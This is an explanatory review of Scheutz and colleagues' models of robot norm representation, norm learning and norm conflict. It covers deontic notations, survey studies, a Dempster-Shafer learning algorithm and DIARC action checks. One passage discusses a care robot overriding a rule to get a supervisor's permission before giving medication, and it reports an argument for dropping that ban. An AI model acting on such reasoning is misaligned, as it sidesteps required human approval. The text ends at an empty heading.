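# Matthias Scheutz's computational models of norm representation and norm learning

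## What does a norm consist of in Scheutz's models?

Social and moral norms are shared rules about what people should, may and must not do in a given situation. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, has worked since 2014 on formal models that would let a robot represent norms, learn them from people and act on them. He has done most of this work with collaborators, chiefly Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University who studies how norms work in the human mind.

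Nobody can list in advance all the norms a robot needs in a home or a hospital ward, because there are too many and most hold only in some places. Malle (2015), in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically*, speculated that people know more norms than they know words in their native language. *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017), from DARPA, the US military research agency that funded some of the later work, describes a phone ringing in a quiet library. Its owner hurries to silence it, whispers a few words and goes outside to talk normally. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, identify three norms in a similar scene: one should answer when someone calls, one must not talk on the phone in a library, and one may whisper there briefly.

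The programme began with a grant from the US Office of Naval Research to Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and aimed to give robots "moral competence". Scheutz was the principal investigator, with Malle and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer as co-investigators. In an interview for Brown University, Malle said this competence meant knowing the norms of one's community, guiding one's behaviour by them, noticing and judging when others break them, and having the words to justify a breach or apologise for it. One of his examples was a medical robot whose cancer patient begs for more morphine while nobody can reach the supervising doctor. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz (2015) argued that the other parts of moral competence require a system of norms, since norms are the standard people use to assess moral decisions and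 behaviour.

### The working definition

Malle, Bello and Scheutz give the group's fullest definition of a norm in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019). They define a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community in fact follow the instruction (prevalence) and enough of them demand that the others follow it too (normative demand).

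Norms differ from habits and tastes in that people demand them of each other. Putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference because nobody demands it of others, whereas queuing to order the coffee is a norm because people do. Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity are not norms under this definition because they bear on many kinds of action across many situations, while a norm requires something fairly specific in a specific place. The definition does not include punishment, since a community might have a norm that everybody has always followed and nobody has ever had to enforce.

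Malle and colleagues also hold that an agent has a norm only if it knows that the two conditions hold. It complies with the norm only if it also follows the instruction because they hold. A vacuum cleaner that happens to be silent in a library is therefore not complying with a norm.

Norms in these models are prescriptions (what one is supposed to do), prohibitions (what one must not do) or permissions (what one may do). The first two types fit the definition well, but permissions fit badly, because a permission is not an instruction to act, and nobody demands that library visitors use the computers. This is a little awkward, since the first published results and the first learning algorithm both concern permissions. The definition also leaves "enough" unspecified. Scheutz and his co-authors accept that strong demand for a norm can linger as compliance falls, but they give no threshold at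 which it stops being a norm.

### Norms as a network

A person or robot has to store thousands of norms and find the right ones in time. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015), a conference paper that became a book chapter in 2017, proposed that the human norm system has four properties. People learn norms flexibly, even though all norms share a general logical format. They store norms in a structured way, and the context activates the ones that apply. They also keep updating the whole system.

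They left open how activation works and offered two models. In the first, the agent gathers features of its surroundings until it is fairly sure which context it is in (shelves, reading desks and hushed voices make a library likely), and the context then activates its whole set of norms. In the second, individual features activate norms directly, without the agent identifying the context. A chair activates norms about chairs, and somebody else's phone activates norms about other people's phones. Because the same features tend to occur together, the right set of norms usually results.

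The 2019 paper develops this sketch into something closer to a data structure. Each node in the network is an action instruction with its own degree of normative demand. A link between two nodes represents the probability that the same context activates both. Malle and colleagues expect the network to have a core of strong or widely shared norms, weaker norms at the periphery, and dense clusters for particular contexts, joined by a few linking nodes.

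The models represent a norm's demand in degrees because people talk about it in degrees. In four studies reported in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle, 2020), people consistently ranked expressions of demand by strength and largely agreed on the ranking. For prohibitions, the order runs from "frowned upon" through "unacceptable" to "forbidden". Studies from outside the group, reported by García Olier and with 479 participants in total, give some support. In them, the strength of a broken norm changed how far people saw the breach as a cause of what followed. Earlier work had only compared breaking a norm with not breaking one.

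Prevalence is a separate parameter from demand. The two usually rise and fall together, and the 2019 paper suggests treating demand, as a first approximation, as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as how severe the consequences of a breach are. But a weakly demanded norm can still be very widely followed if following it benefits people. A robot that only counted how many people do something would misjudge how strongly such a norm is demanded. Degrees of demand also give an agent a reason to break one norm rather than another when norms conflict.

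### Three ways to write a norm down

Scheutz's group has used or proposed several notations for norms. All of them start from deontic logic, which adds operators to ordinary logic: O for obligatory, F for forbidden, P for permissible, and D as a stand-in for any of the three.

In the oldest format, a norm has the form C → D(A), where a context C implies an operator D applied to an action A. One norm in Sarathy and colleagues' version is "X is in the library ⟹ O(X is quiet)". The left side may list several conditions, and the right side may include a negation. An uncertainty interval precedes the norm, a pair of numbers for how well the evidence supports it.

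Malle and colleagues warn that plain implication has unattractive properties for reasoning about duties, and cite a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In the puzzle, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements are consistent, and none follows from the others.

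The second sentence could be written as "he goes → O(he tells them)". A plain implication is true whenever its first half is false, so this one is true just because the man stays at home. So is "he goes → O(he burns their house down)". The obvious fix is to put the whole conditional inside the operator, as O(he goes → he tells them). But from that and his duty to go, standard deontic logic derives a duty to tell them. The third sentence and the fact that he stays at home give a duty not to tell them. Standard deontic logic does not allow both, so a sensible set of statements becomes contradictory. The first problem also affects library norms, since "in the library → O(yell)" is true for anyone outside.

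Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, instead attached the context to the operator, so that the norm about silence becomes O_Lib(quiet), "obligatory-in-the-library: quiet". Chisholm's two conditional duties then belong to different operators, one for going and one for staying, and no longer conflict. But someone has to state separately when a context-bound duty binds an agent, and whether a norm for the library also applies in the rooms inside it. The second question arises even in this small example, since they point out that a library contains a checkout desk, restrooms and conference rooms, where its norms may apply with less force.

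The choice between these two formats matters less for a robot that learns norms than for one that has to derive new duties from old ones. The problems arise when norms are chained together, and a learner that only estimates how well the evidence supports each norm in a given place never chains them. Sarathy and colleagues even say in a footnote that they could do without deontic operators and write "forbidden" as an ordinary predicate.

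The third format, from the 2019 paper, makes D a relation between an action and a context, with a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). In a library, "be quiet" might get 0.95, "whisper briefly" 0.5 and "yell" 0.05 (these values are illustrative). Of the three formats, only this one represents normative demand. Demand is separate from the uncertainty interval, although both use numbers between 0 and 1, so a robot can represent a norm as almost certain to exist but hardly insisted on.

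Malle and colleagues also mention a proposal to represent prevalence in this format as the width of a confidence interval around the demand value. This seems like a mistake, or at least a departure from their own definition, because one number cannot express both how many people comply and how sure the robot is. If a community strongly demands something that few people still do, and the robot has excellent data on both facts, its estimate of the demand is precise and the interval should be narrow, even though prevalence is low.

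### What people report about pictured scenes

Two experiments supplied the human data behind the models. Yoed Kenett, Mowafak Allaham, Joseph Austerweil and Malle presented the first in 2016. In it, 100 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each saw four of eight pictures, which showed a library, a jogging path, a boardroom, a cave, a beach, a restaurant, a public restroom and a vegetable harvest. For each picture, they had 60 seconds to type whatever one is allowed to do there. Other participants typed what one is not allowed to do, or what one is supposed to do.

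Sarathy and colleagues report that, when asked what is permitted in a library, 84% of people named reading and 68% named studying, and both tended to come early in their lists. Fewer people (32%) named being quiet, and it came late. For the jogging path, 87% named walking and 87% named running. Most strikingly, only five of the 56 actions in the eight top-seven lists appeared for more than one scene. In their other 2017 paper on the same study, Sarathy and colleagues put the share of actions unique to one scene at 84% for permissions and 95% for prescriptions. The permissions figure is a little lower than five out of 56 would suggest, probably because they counted actions that appear twice differently in the two papers.

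These percentages come from small groups, because each participant answered only one type of question for half the scenes. All seven library percentages are consistent with a group of 19 people (84% is 16 people), and the jogging percentages are consistent with a group of 15.

The second experiment asked 360 people, again recruited from Mechanical Turk, to recognise norms instead of producing them. Each picture came with 14 actions, and people said whether each action was permitted there (or, in other groups, prohibited or prescribed). Seven actions were "local": people in the first experiment had often named them for that scene. The other seven were imported from the lists for other scenes. For permissions, people accepted 97.2% of local actions and 66.1% of imported ones. How well people tell two such sets apart is usually measured by d′, the difference between the two rates after each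 is converted to a standard score. Here the scores are about 1.91 and 0.42, which gives the reported d′ of 1.49; a value of 0 would mean that people could not tell the sets apart.

The high rate for local actions is partly built in, since the researchers chose actions that similar people had already called permitted. The main finding is the gap between local and imported actions, which varied a lot. People accepted 43% of the imported actions in the library and 75% on the jogging path. The two experiments therefore support different claims. People very consistently *mention* different norms in different places, but that does not mean the norms *apply* only in those places. Malle, Bello and Scheutz write that 95% of the prescriptions people stated "applied uniquely" to one context, but a count of mentions cannot establish this.

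In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, a follow-up without Scheutz, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) concede this point and add a complication about prohibitions. In a typing task with the same eight scenes, 119 participants produced an average of 6.4 prescriptions and 5.0 prohibitions per scene, and they agreed less on the prohibitions. Among the ten most frequent norms of each type for each scene, 87.5% of prescriptions were unique to one scene, compared with 48.8% of prohibitions. The difference also appeared in a larger replication that asked what was "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", so the extra work of processing a negation does not explain it. The replication also asked some people what came to mind for a scene. For the restaurant, only one of the top ten prescriptions matched a top-ten association, which is decent evidence that the task elicits norms and not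 just associations with restaurants.

The recognition task in the same paper has the same number of recruits, the same scenes and the same questions as the 2017 experiment, so it is probably a fuller analysis of the same data and not an independent confirmation. It adds response times:

| Norm type | "Yes" to local actions | "Yes" to imported actions | Time for a local "yes" | Time for an imported "yes" |
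|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permission | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibition | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

Malle and colleagues think this reflects two different processes. Seeing a place immediately brings its prescriptions to mind, so people recognise them quickly. Prohibitions mostly stay in the background until someone considers a particular action, since it would be wasteful to think of the ban on murder at every beach. They could not readily explain why people were even slower to recognise local prohibitions than imported ones, and they mention an ongoing replication with new scenes in which the two were equally slow.

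If they are right, a robot should treat the three operators differently, although the first two notations treat them alike. The 2019 paper already suggested giving them different roles in planning: prescriptions create goals, permissions confirm goals the robot already has, and prohibitions stop the robot when its plan conflicts with one. Checking every possible plan against every prohibition could quickly become unmanageable, so it suggests starting from the prescriptions for the current context.

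Context specificity is well supported for pictures of public places and people who answer questions online, and the support is stronger for prescriptions and permissions than for prohibitions. The scenes were also easy to tell apart, since a cave and a boardroom share few norms. Eight kinds of restaurant would be a harder test. No one directly measured the two conditions in the definition. The share of people who name or accept a norm is not the share who follow it, and it doesn't measure how strongly they demand it of others, although the 2019 paper reports naming rates under the heading of prevalence.

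There is much less evidence for the network. The 2019 paper shows a diagram of library prescriptions that cluster together, but Malle and colleagues wrote two years later that they had no direct evidence for how norms are organised in the mind, apart from a correlation showing that people tend to mention widely shared norms earlier. That correlation was −0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. It fits a network with a core and a periphery, but it would fit a plain list sorted by strength just as well. Co-activation cannot settle the matter either, because if each feature of a scene activates its own norms, as in the second model from 2015, norms will come to mind together without any links between them. Pictures that mix features of two places, such as a dinner table set between library shelves, might distinguish the models. People should mostly report the norms of one place if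 they first settle on a context, but a mixture if each feature activates its own norms.

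## How does a robot learn from people which actions are allowed in a place?

In both of their 2017 papers, Sarathy and colleagues used the same algorithm to learn permissions from yes-or-no answers in the recognition experiment, in which people judged 14 actions for each pictured scene. The algorithm gives each norm an uncertainty interval, which comes from Dempster-Shafer theory. Arthur Dempster laid the groundwork for the theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general mathematics of evidence in 1976.

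### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Suppose a robot has to work out whether talking is forbidden in a library. Ordinary probability splits a total of 1 between "forbidden" and "not forbidden". Dempster-Shafer theory also distributes a total of 1, called mass, but it can assign some of that to the pair "forbidden or not forbidden" without dividing it between them.

Suppose 0.3 of the mass supports "forbidden", 0.4 supports "not forbidden", and the remaining 0.3 is assigned to the pair without favoring either. The belief in a claim is the mass that supports it specifically, so the belief in "forbidden" is 0.3. Its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in the opposite claim, which gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The interval for "talking is forbidden" is therefore [0.3, 0.6]. With more than two possibilities, Bel(A) is the total mass of all subsets of A, and Pl(A) is still 1 − Bel(not A).

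A robot that knows nothing about talking in libraries leaves all the mass on the pair, which gives [0, 1]. A robot with strong evidence that the chance is even puts 0.5 on each side, which gives [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability of 0.5 would not distinguish these two cases. Gelman (2006), in *The Boxer, the Wrestler, and the Coin Flip*, illustrates the problem with a fight between the world's greatest boxer and the world's greatest wrestler, in which someone who has no idea who would win must still give a probability. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, defends Dempster-Shafer belief functions as a general model of how strongly people should believe things.

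Sarathy and colleagues give several intervals for a library. "Yelling is forbidden" has [0.9, 1], which means strong support and no evidence against. "Reading is permitted" has [0.8, 0.95], with 0.05 against. "Talking is obligatory" has [0, 0.3], which means no support and 0.7 against, while "talking is forbidden" has the [0.3, 0.6] worked out above. These last two intervals are both 0.3 wide, so the robot has the same amount of evidence in each case, although Sarathy and colleagues call the second one wider and treat that as a sign of little evidence. The evidence behind [0.3, 0.6] is conflicting rather than scarce.

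### The algorithm

The algorithm works on one norm frame at a time, such as the 14 possible permissions for the library. It takes evidence from sources, which could be visitors, librarians or signs. Each source gives each norm an endorsement of 1 (yes), 0 (no) or unknown. Each source also has a weight for its reliability.

A full set of yes-or-no answers is a string of 14 ones and zeros. The algorithm treats every possible string as one hypothesis about what the library permits, which makes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 hypotheses. At the start, all the mass sits on the whole set of hypotheses, so every norm has the interval [0, 1]. For each source's answers d and each norm N, the algorithm then calculates:

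Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

Pl(N | d) = Pl(N ∩ d) / [Pl(N ∩ d) + Bel(d \ N)]

Here d is the set of hypotheses that fit the answers. The norm holds in those in N ∩ d and doesn't hold in those in d \ N. If the source said yes to N, d \ N is empty and both results are 1. If the source said no, N ∩ d is empty and both are 0. If the answer is unknown, neither set is empty and the mass isn't divided between them, so the result is [0, 1].

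These results assume that the belief and plausibility on the right-hand side describe the new source's evidence, as they do in the general rule Sarathy and colleagues start from. If these values described the robot's own beliefs, the first "yes" would produce zero divided by zero.

The last step is a weighted average, in which p1 and p2 add up to 1:

new interval = p1 × old interval + p2 × evidence

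With p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1, weights chosen here only for illustration, four answers change the interval as follows:

| Answer | Evidence | New interval |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | [0, 1] |
| yes | [1, 1] | [0.1, 1] |
| yes | [1, 1] | [0.19, 1] |
| no | [0, 0] | [0.171, 0.9] |
| unknown | [0, 1] | [0.154, 0.91] |

Neither 2017 paper states the values of p1 and p2 used to produce its results. Whatever those values are, every definite answer, yes or no, multiplies the width of the interval by p1, and recent answers count for more than old ones. If p1 is constant, the width after n definite answers is p1 to the power n, however much people disagree.

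It is less clear how a source's reliability enters the calculation. The two conditional formulas give the same result for a source with weight 0.2 as for one with weight 1, because the weight cancels out. Reliability would most naturally enter through p2, which the algorithm sets anew for each answer. Both tests gave every participant the same weight, so they don't show whether it does.

### The library, the jogging path and the boardroom

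The first test used six actions for the library and six for the jogging path. Running, sitting, walking and washing hands appeared in both sets, so the algorithm had to learn about these actions separately for each place. Sarathy and colleagues gave it judgments from 30 participants per context in a fixed order. The intervals started wide, then narrowed around the share of people who had said yes. Repeated runs in random orders produced similar final intervals.

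In the second test, two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom and learned from people's answers, which they treated as observations. One agent always knew where it was, while the other was unsure near the door and counted what it observed there towards both places. The data covered reading, listening, talking and walking in both places, but computer use only in the library and drinking only in the boardroom.

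| Permitted action | People who said yes | Sure agent | Unsure agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, library | 100% | [0.63, 1.0] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Reading, boardroom | 93% | [0.59, 0.95] | [0.73, 0.95] |
| Listening, library | 96% | [0.61, 0.98] | [0.77, 0.99] |
| Listening, boardroom | 100% | [0.63, 1.0] | [0.76, 0.99] |
| Talking, library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
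| Walking, library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers, library | 95% | [0.60, 0.96] | [0.36, 0.98] |
| Using computers, boardroom | – | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |
| Drinking, library | – | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |
| Drinking, boardroom | 72% | [0.44, 0.81] | [0.44, 0.81] |

Sarathy and colleagues write that the intervals approach the human averages but keep a level of uncertainty that reflects people's imperfect agreement. The interval widths, calculated from their table, contradict the second claim. Wherever the sure agent had data, its intervals are between 0.36 and 0.38 wide. The interval is 0.37 wide both for reading in the library, which everybody accepted, and for talking there, which only 42% accepted. The width therefore reflects the amount of evidence rather than the amount of disagreement. If each context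 supplied 30 answers, as in the jogging test, p1 must have been about 0.967.

All ten of the sure agent's intervals contain the human average, but the update rule practically guarantees this. Each yes adds to the support for a norm and each no adds to the opposition, so the share of yes answers has to fall between the two ends, apart from small effects of order. Dividing α by all the evidence for and against, α + (1 − β), recovers the human average to within about 0.02 for all ten norms. For talking in the library, this gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.36) = 0.43. The centre of the interval, which Sarathy and colleagues treat as the estimate, is less accurate. For reading in the library it is 0.815, although everybody said yes, because taking the centre counts whatever the robot doesn't know as half yes and half no.

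The unsure agent's results are more worrying. Eight of its intervals are only 0.21 to 0.23 wide, because it counted some observations twice. Of the ten intervals that can be compared with a human average, six don't contain it, although two of those miss by only 0.01. Everyone accepts talking in a boardroom, and this pushed the agent's interval for talking in the library well above 42%. Its interval for walking in the library was pushed down instead. Sarathy and colleagues had expected an agent that was unsure of its context to be less certain of its norms, but also to have narrower intervals because of the extra observations. These expectations conflict, and the results mostly matched the second, so the agent with worse information usually looks more certain.

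The theory offers a remedy in which a "yes" could count as [0.5, 1] instead of [1, 1] if the agent is only half sure that it is in the library, leaving half the mass uncommitted. Sarathy and colleagues instead suggest that agents could compare their intervals and agree if these overlap or have similar centres. Overlap seems too weak a test, because the two agents' intervals for talking in the library overlap between 0.57 and 0.64 even though one agent leans slightly against permitting it and the other leans clearly towards permitting it.

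### Survey answers are not observations

Sarathy and colleagues describe this as learning from observation, and propose that a person seen reading in a library endorses the permission to read there. But the data were survey answers, which include "no" answers, and behaviour rarely provides those. Somebody who isn't running may think running is forbidden or may just prefer to sit. If the robot records "unknown" for everything people don't do, β never falls below 1, and the robot can never learn that an action is not permitted. If it records "no", it will doubt that reading is permitted in a library where most visitors use computers. The robot would have to get the missing evidence from frowns, signs and complaints. Evidence from compliant behaviour is also easy to neglect. In one run in *NormGym* (2026), an AI agent watched others make 173 moves that contradicted its belief about a norm, and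 revised that belief only after breaking the norm itself.

The tests were also limited to permissions, and the contexts were already labelled, so the system did not have to recognise a library or decide whether a library and a bookshop need separate norms. Another limit is that the number of hypotheses doubles with each added norm, so a frame of 30 norms would have more than a billion.

This last problem is avoidable when the answers are plain yes or no, because each norm's update depends only on its previous interval and the latest answer, so two numbers per norm would be enough. The full set of strings would be useful for representing links between norms, for example that people who forbid talking also forbid yelling. Sarathy and colleagues list this as an advantage of their format, but the algorithm returns a separate interval for each norm and doesn't report links between them.

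### Later uses of the algorithm

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) used the interval format on a real robot. They drove Pepper, a humanoid robot, through ten places on the Penn State campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper learned to recognise the type of place from its camera. It was right at four of the five places whose type was new to it and at four of the five whose type was familiar. At each place it then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions, such as talking loudly or walking, were permitted. An experimenter typed answers based on the 2017 studies, so the experiment tested the robot's learning procedure more than the norms.

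Ayub and Wagner's change to the starting point loses much of the benefit of Dempster-Shafer theory. The first answer Pepper received about an action set the interval to [0, 0] or [1, 1], complete certainty, instead of moving it a little from [0, 1]. When the experimenter said that quiet talking was not permitted in one library but permitted in the next, the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. Read plainly, [0, 0.5] means that nothing supports the permission, although one of the two answers did.

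Ayub and Wagner's table of results has 24 intervals, 18 of them completely certain and six mixed. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, and each mixed interval requires at least two answers, so each of the 18 certain ones must come from a single answer. Whenever Pepper asked about the same action twice in the same type of place, it got one yes and one no. Ayub and Wagner did not use the learned norms to choose actions, and left that for future work.

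*Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* (Wen, Siddiqui and Williams, 2020) applies the algorithm to indirect requests. "Can you get some noodles?" is literally a question about ability, but a waiter should take it as an order. Each norm links an utterance and a context to an intention. In the first experiment, 163 people wrote down what the speaker of such a sentence might mean. In the second, 37 people in a laboratory each imagined two of four scenarios, in which they either were or were not a waiter, in a restaurant or a friend's house. For each scenario, they chose from six interpretations of each of five sentences.

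The published intervals make it possible to work out the weight that the 2017 papers don't state. For "Can you get some noodles?", the percentages fit 37 answers and every interval is about 0.267 wide, which implies p1 ≈ 0.965. The same weight predicts a width of about 0.07 for norms with 74 answers, where the rounded intervals give 0.08. It is also very close to the 0.967 estimated for the boardroom test. Order matters too: two interpretations that 43.2% of people chose ended with [0.343, 0.610] and [0.308, 0.576]. (Another pair, both listed at 27%, differ by much more, but [0.024, 0.291] is too low for ten yes answers out of 37 at this weight. The second 27% is probably a misprint for 2.7%, or one person.)

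Wen and colleagues note that the width of a norm's interval follows from the number of data points. They then keep only norms whose interval is centred above a threshold, which leaves 115 norms at 0.5 and six at 0.81. They suggest that this can select norms with the right amount of context. However, a threshold of 0.81 could not have kept any norm that specified both the building and the listener's job. Each such norm had at most 20 answers, which makes its interval at least about 0.49 wide, so its centre could not exceed about 0.76 even if everybody agreed. Whether or not the context matters, the threshold favours general norms because more people answered questions about them.

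### Learning from what people say about norms

People also state norms outright. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that learns from sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom". It records how people evaluate an action separately from how often they do it, so it can represent cheating as both common and impermissible. The system recognised all 100 norm sentences in its training data and wrongly found norms in four of the 135 other sentences. After training, it answered all 94 questions about the norms correctly. The researchers wrote simple sentences or simplified existing ones, so these results mainly show that the pipeline works.

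Olson and Forbus combine evidence with Dempster's original rule instead of an average. The rule multiplies the masses of two sources, discards any mass assigned to a contradiction and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In 2024 the pair illustrated this with a visitor to an imaginary island. A friend says that nobody has to wear shoes in public, and the visitor gives this a reliability of 0.9. Then a barista, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on shoes, and the visitor gives this a reliability of only 0.3. The two claims contradict each other, so the rule discards 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of the mass, which leaves 0.73. The belief that shoes are not required is then 0.9 × 0.7 / 0.73 = 0.863, and its plausibility is 0.959.

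They also proposed axioms for learning from testimony. The result should reflect what speakers agree on and not depend on the order or grouping of their statements. Counting the same statement twice should not change the result, and no speaker should cancel out the others. The 2017 rule fails the order axiom. With p1 = 0.9, "yes, no" gives [0.09, 0.9], while "no, yes" gives [0.1, 0.91]. Sarathy and colleagues regard sensitivity to order as a useful option, and it would be useful if the latest evidence were the best guide to a changing norm.

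Dempster's rule reduces uncertainty much faster. In an example about eating on a bus, there are five sources, made up of people and signs. Two indicate that eating is optional, two that it is forbidden and one that it is required. If each source has a reliability of 0.9, less than 0.01 of the mass remains uncommitted. The disagreement is still visible, since "optional" and "forbidden" each end up with a belief of about 0.47, but the system treats the split as well established after five pieces of evidence.

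The pair argue against using ordinary Bayesian probability because nobody has prior probabilities for what a community privately believes. But a hearer can estimate how often people speak honestly in a given situation by considering how honest they themselves would be. Belief functions turn that estimate into support for a norm. The pair concede that a robot has no experience of its own on which to base the estimate.

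This argument is reasonable for testimony but much weaker for the 2017 survey data. A Bayesian could start by treating every possible share of yes answers as equally likely, then update on each reply. This method also distinguishes ignorance from a known even split. Unlike the interval widths, its standard deviation would be smaller when people agree. After 30 answers, it would be about 0.09 if 13 people had said yes and 0.03 if all of them had.

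Neither averaging nor Dempster's rule distinguishes a community that disagrees from one that has changed its mind. With p1 = 0.965, a norm that everyone used to accept would need 20 refusals in a row before its plausibility fell below 0.5. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) replaces degrees of belief with a time stamp on each statement. If someone says "Do not share my medical records" and later "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking", the second statement adds an exception to the first. A general ban after that would cancel the exception. The system assumes that sharing private information is forbidden until the person says otherwise. It answered all 1,536 test dialogues correctly, but these were synthetic, concerned only the sharing of preferences and involved one person's norms at a time.

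## What does a robot do when it cannot obey all its norms?

A robot that has learned every norm correctly may still be unable to obey them all. Scheutz and Malle's *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014) describes a robot that cares for a largely immobile person at home. The robot must keep the person's pain as low as possible, and it must get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medication. One morning the person is in excruciating pain and asks for painkillers. The robot knows they would do no harm, but the wireless connection is down and it cannot reach the supervisor. It faces a norm conflict because it can relieve the pain only by giving medication without permission.

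Scheutz and Malle think such conflicts can arise almost anywhere. Suppose an action would hurt one person and inaction would hurt another. A robot that must avoid harm and follow orders cannot obey both norms, whether it is ordered to act or not to act.

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, a chapter from the same period, Scheutz considered whether programmers could solve the problem with a few extra rules. If they only block a list of impermissible actions, the robot may do nothing, which can also be wrong. They could tell it to choose the best action that isn't on the list, but in a dilemma every option is on the list, including doing nothing. The robot could then choose the action with the highest utility, a number for how good the results are by its own standards, but those standards may have little to do with morality. For example, a robot that counts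 energy use against an action might call for help and wait when it ought to carry a badly wounded person to hospital. Scheutz doubted that adding moral values to the utilities would be enough, because the robot will rarely have the right numbers for everybody's harms and benefits, or the time to get them.

Scheutz concluded that robots need to represent norms explicitly and reason with them, as people do. A human carer might give the painkillers and justify the decision to the supervisor afterwards, so a robot would also need a record of what it did and why.

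### Checking actions against a list

The group built its first answer into DIARC (Distributed, Integrated, Affect, Reflection, Cognition), the software architecture that runs its robots. DIARC combines components for vision, navigation, planning and language. One of them, the Action Manager, carries out scripts, which are sequences of actions that achieve a goal. In Scheutz and Malle's 2014 design, it works as follows:

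1. Each script starts with a set of impermissible actions, which can differ from one context to another.
2. The Action Manager checks whether each action in the script belongs to that set.
3. If an action does, the Action Manager looks for a permissible alternative, and may ask the task planner for a whole new plan.
4. If it finds none, it asks a moral reasoner (if the robot has one) whether to override the ban, for instance because not acting would be worse.
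5. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the action, which stays on the list. Otherwise the script fails.
6. Throughout, the Action Manager stores a trace of the execution, including the points at which it found alternatives or proposed overrides.

A second extension covers impermissible states. It is easier to tell a robot that the patient must not become dehydrated than to list every action that could lead to dehydration. But the robot must then work out whether its goal state implies an impermissible one, and this reasoning may never finish. Scheutz and Malle did not know how best to limit it.

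*Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) presented a first attempt at such a system. It can detect some norm violations and consult an ethical reasoner in a dilemma. It also keeps track of its actions and any resulting states that might have violated norms, so that it can justify itself to people who blame it.

Jackson, Li and colleagues, who later extended DIARC, call its earlier moral reasoning rudimentary in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (2021). They say the robot never took a forbidden action, or one known to lead directly to a forbidden state, whatever the context. That is stricter than the 2014 design, which allowed overrides and different lists for different contexts. This was partly because the robot could not continuously perceive its context, which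 made context-specific bans impractical.

In the elder-care case, this procedure leads the robot to use its moral reasoner, but the 2014 design doesn't specify how the reasoner would decide. Scheutz and Malle suggest one solution, based on the principle, associated with Kant, that "ought" implies "can". They reason that the robot cannot get permission, so it has no duty to get it, and it can then also drop the ban on giving painkillers without permission. The principle doesn't seem to justify this last step, because the robot can obey the ban by withholding the painkillers.

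*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposes reasoning by analogy for situations that no list covers. In its example, somebody in a kitchen asks a robot for something to cut a tomato, and the robot plans to walk over with a knife. Before each action, the robot compares its plan with stored scenarios and scores their structural similarity. The closest match (0.4465) is a scenario in which someone surprises a person from behind and hits them with a baseball bat. The next closest are surprising a person with flowers (0.4285) and warning others while carrying a hot saucepan behind them (0.2910). Because the bat attack is a moral violation, the robot changes its plan and alerts the person before approaching. The saucepan scenario then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead.

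This check depends only on the closest scenario, so a difference of 0.018 decided the outcome. If the flowers had scored slightly higher than the bat, the robot would have approached with a knife without giving a warning. If no modified plan passes, the procedure returns an error, so it doesn't resolve dilemmas either. In late 2017, Scheutz still wrote in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence, a judgment that presumably covers DIARC.

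### Why a conflict can make everything obligatory

A moral reasoner that used standard deontic logic would have a worse problem than indecision, because two conflicting obligations would make everything obligatory. Let M stand for giving the painkillers and ¬M for not giving them. The robot has both O(M) and O(¬M), which standard deontic logic lets it combine into O(M and ¬M). In this logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Since everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, the robot can derive O(X) for any X. Logicians call this normative explosion. Adding a principle that nobody has impossible duties doesn't help, because the robot's two duties then contradict that principle, and anything follows from that contradiction too.

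Daniel Kasenberg, a computer scientist in Scheutz's laboratory, worked with him on a way to avoid this problem. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) point out that logicians can block the explosion only by weakening or giving up principles that had seemed self-evident. Their robot avoids the explosion by never deriving duties from other duties. Instead, it looks for the course of action that breaks its norms as little as possible, giving more weight to important norms.

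### Suspending norms at a price

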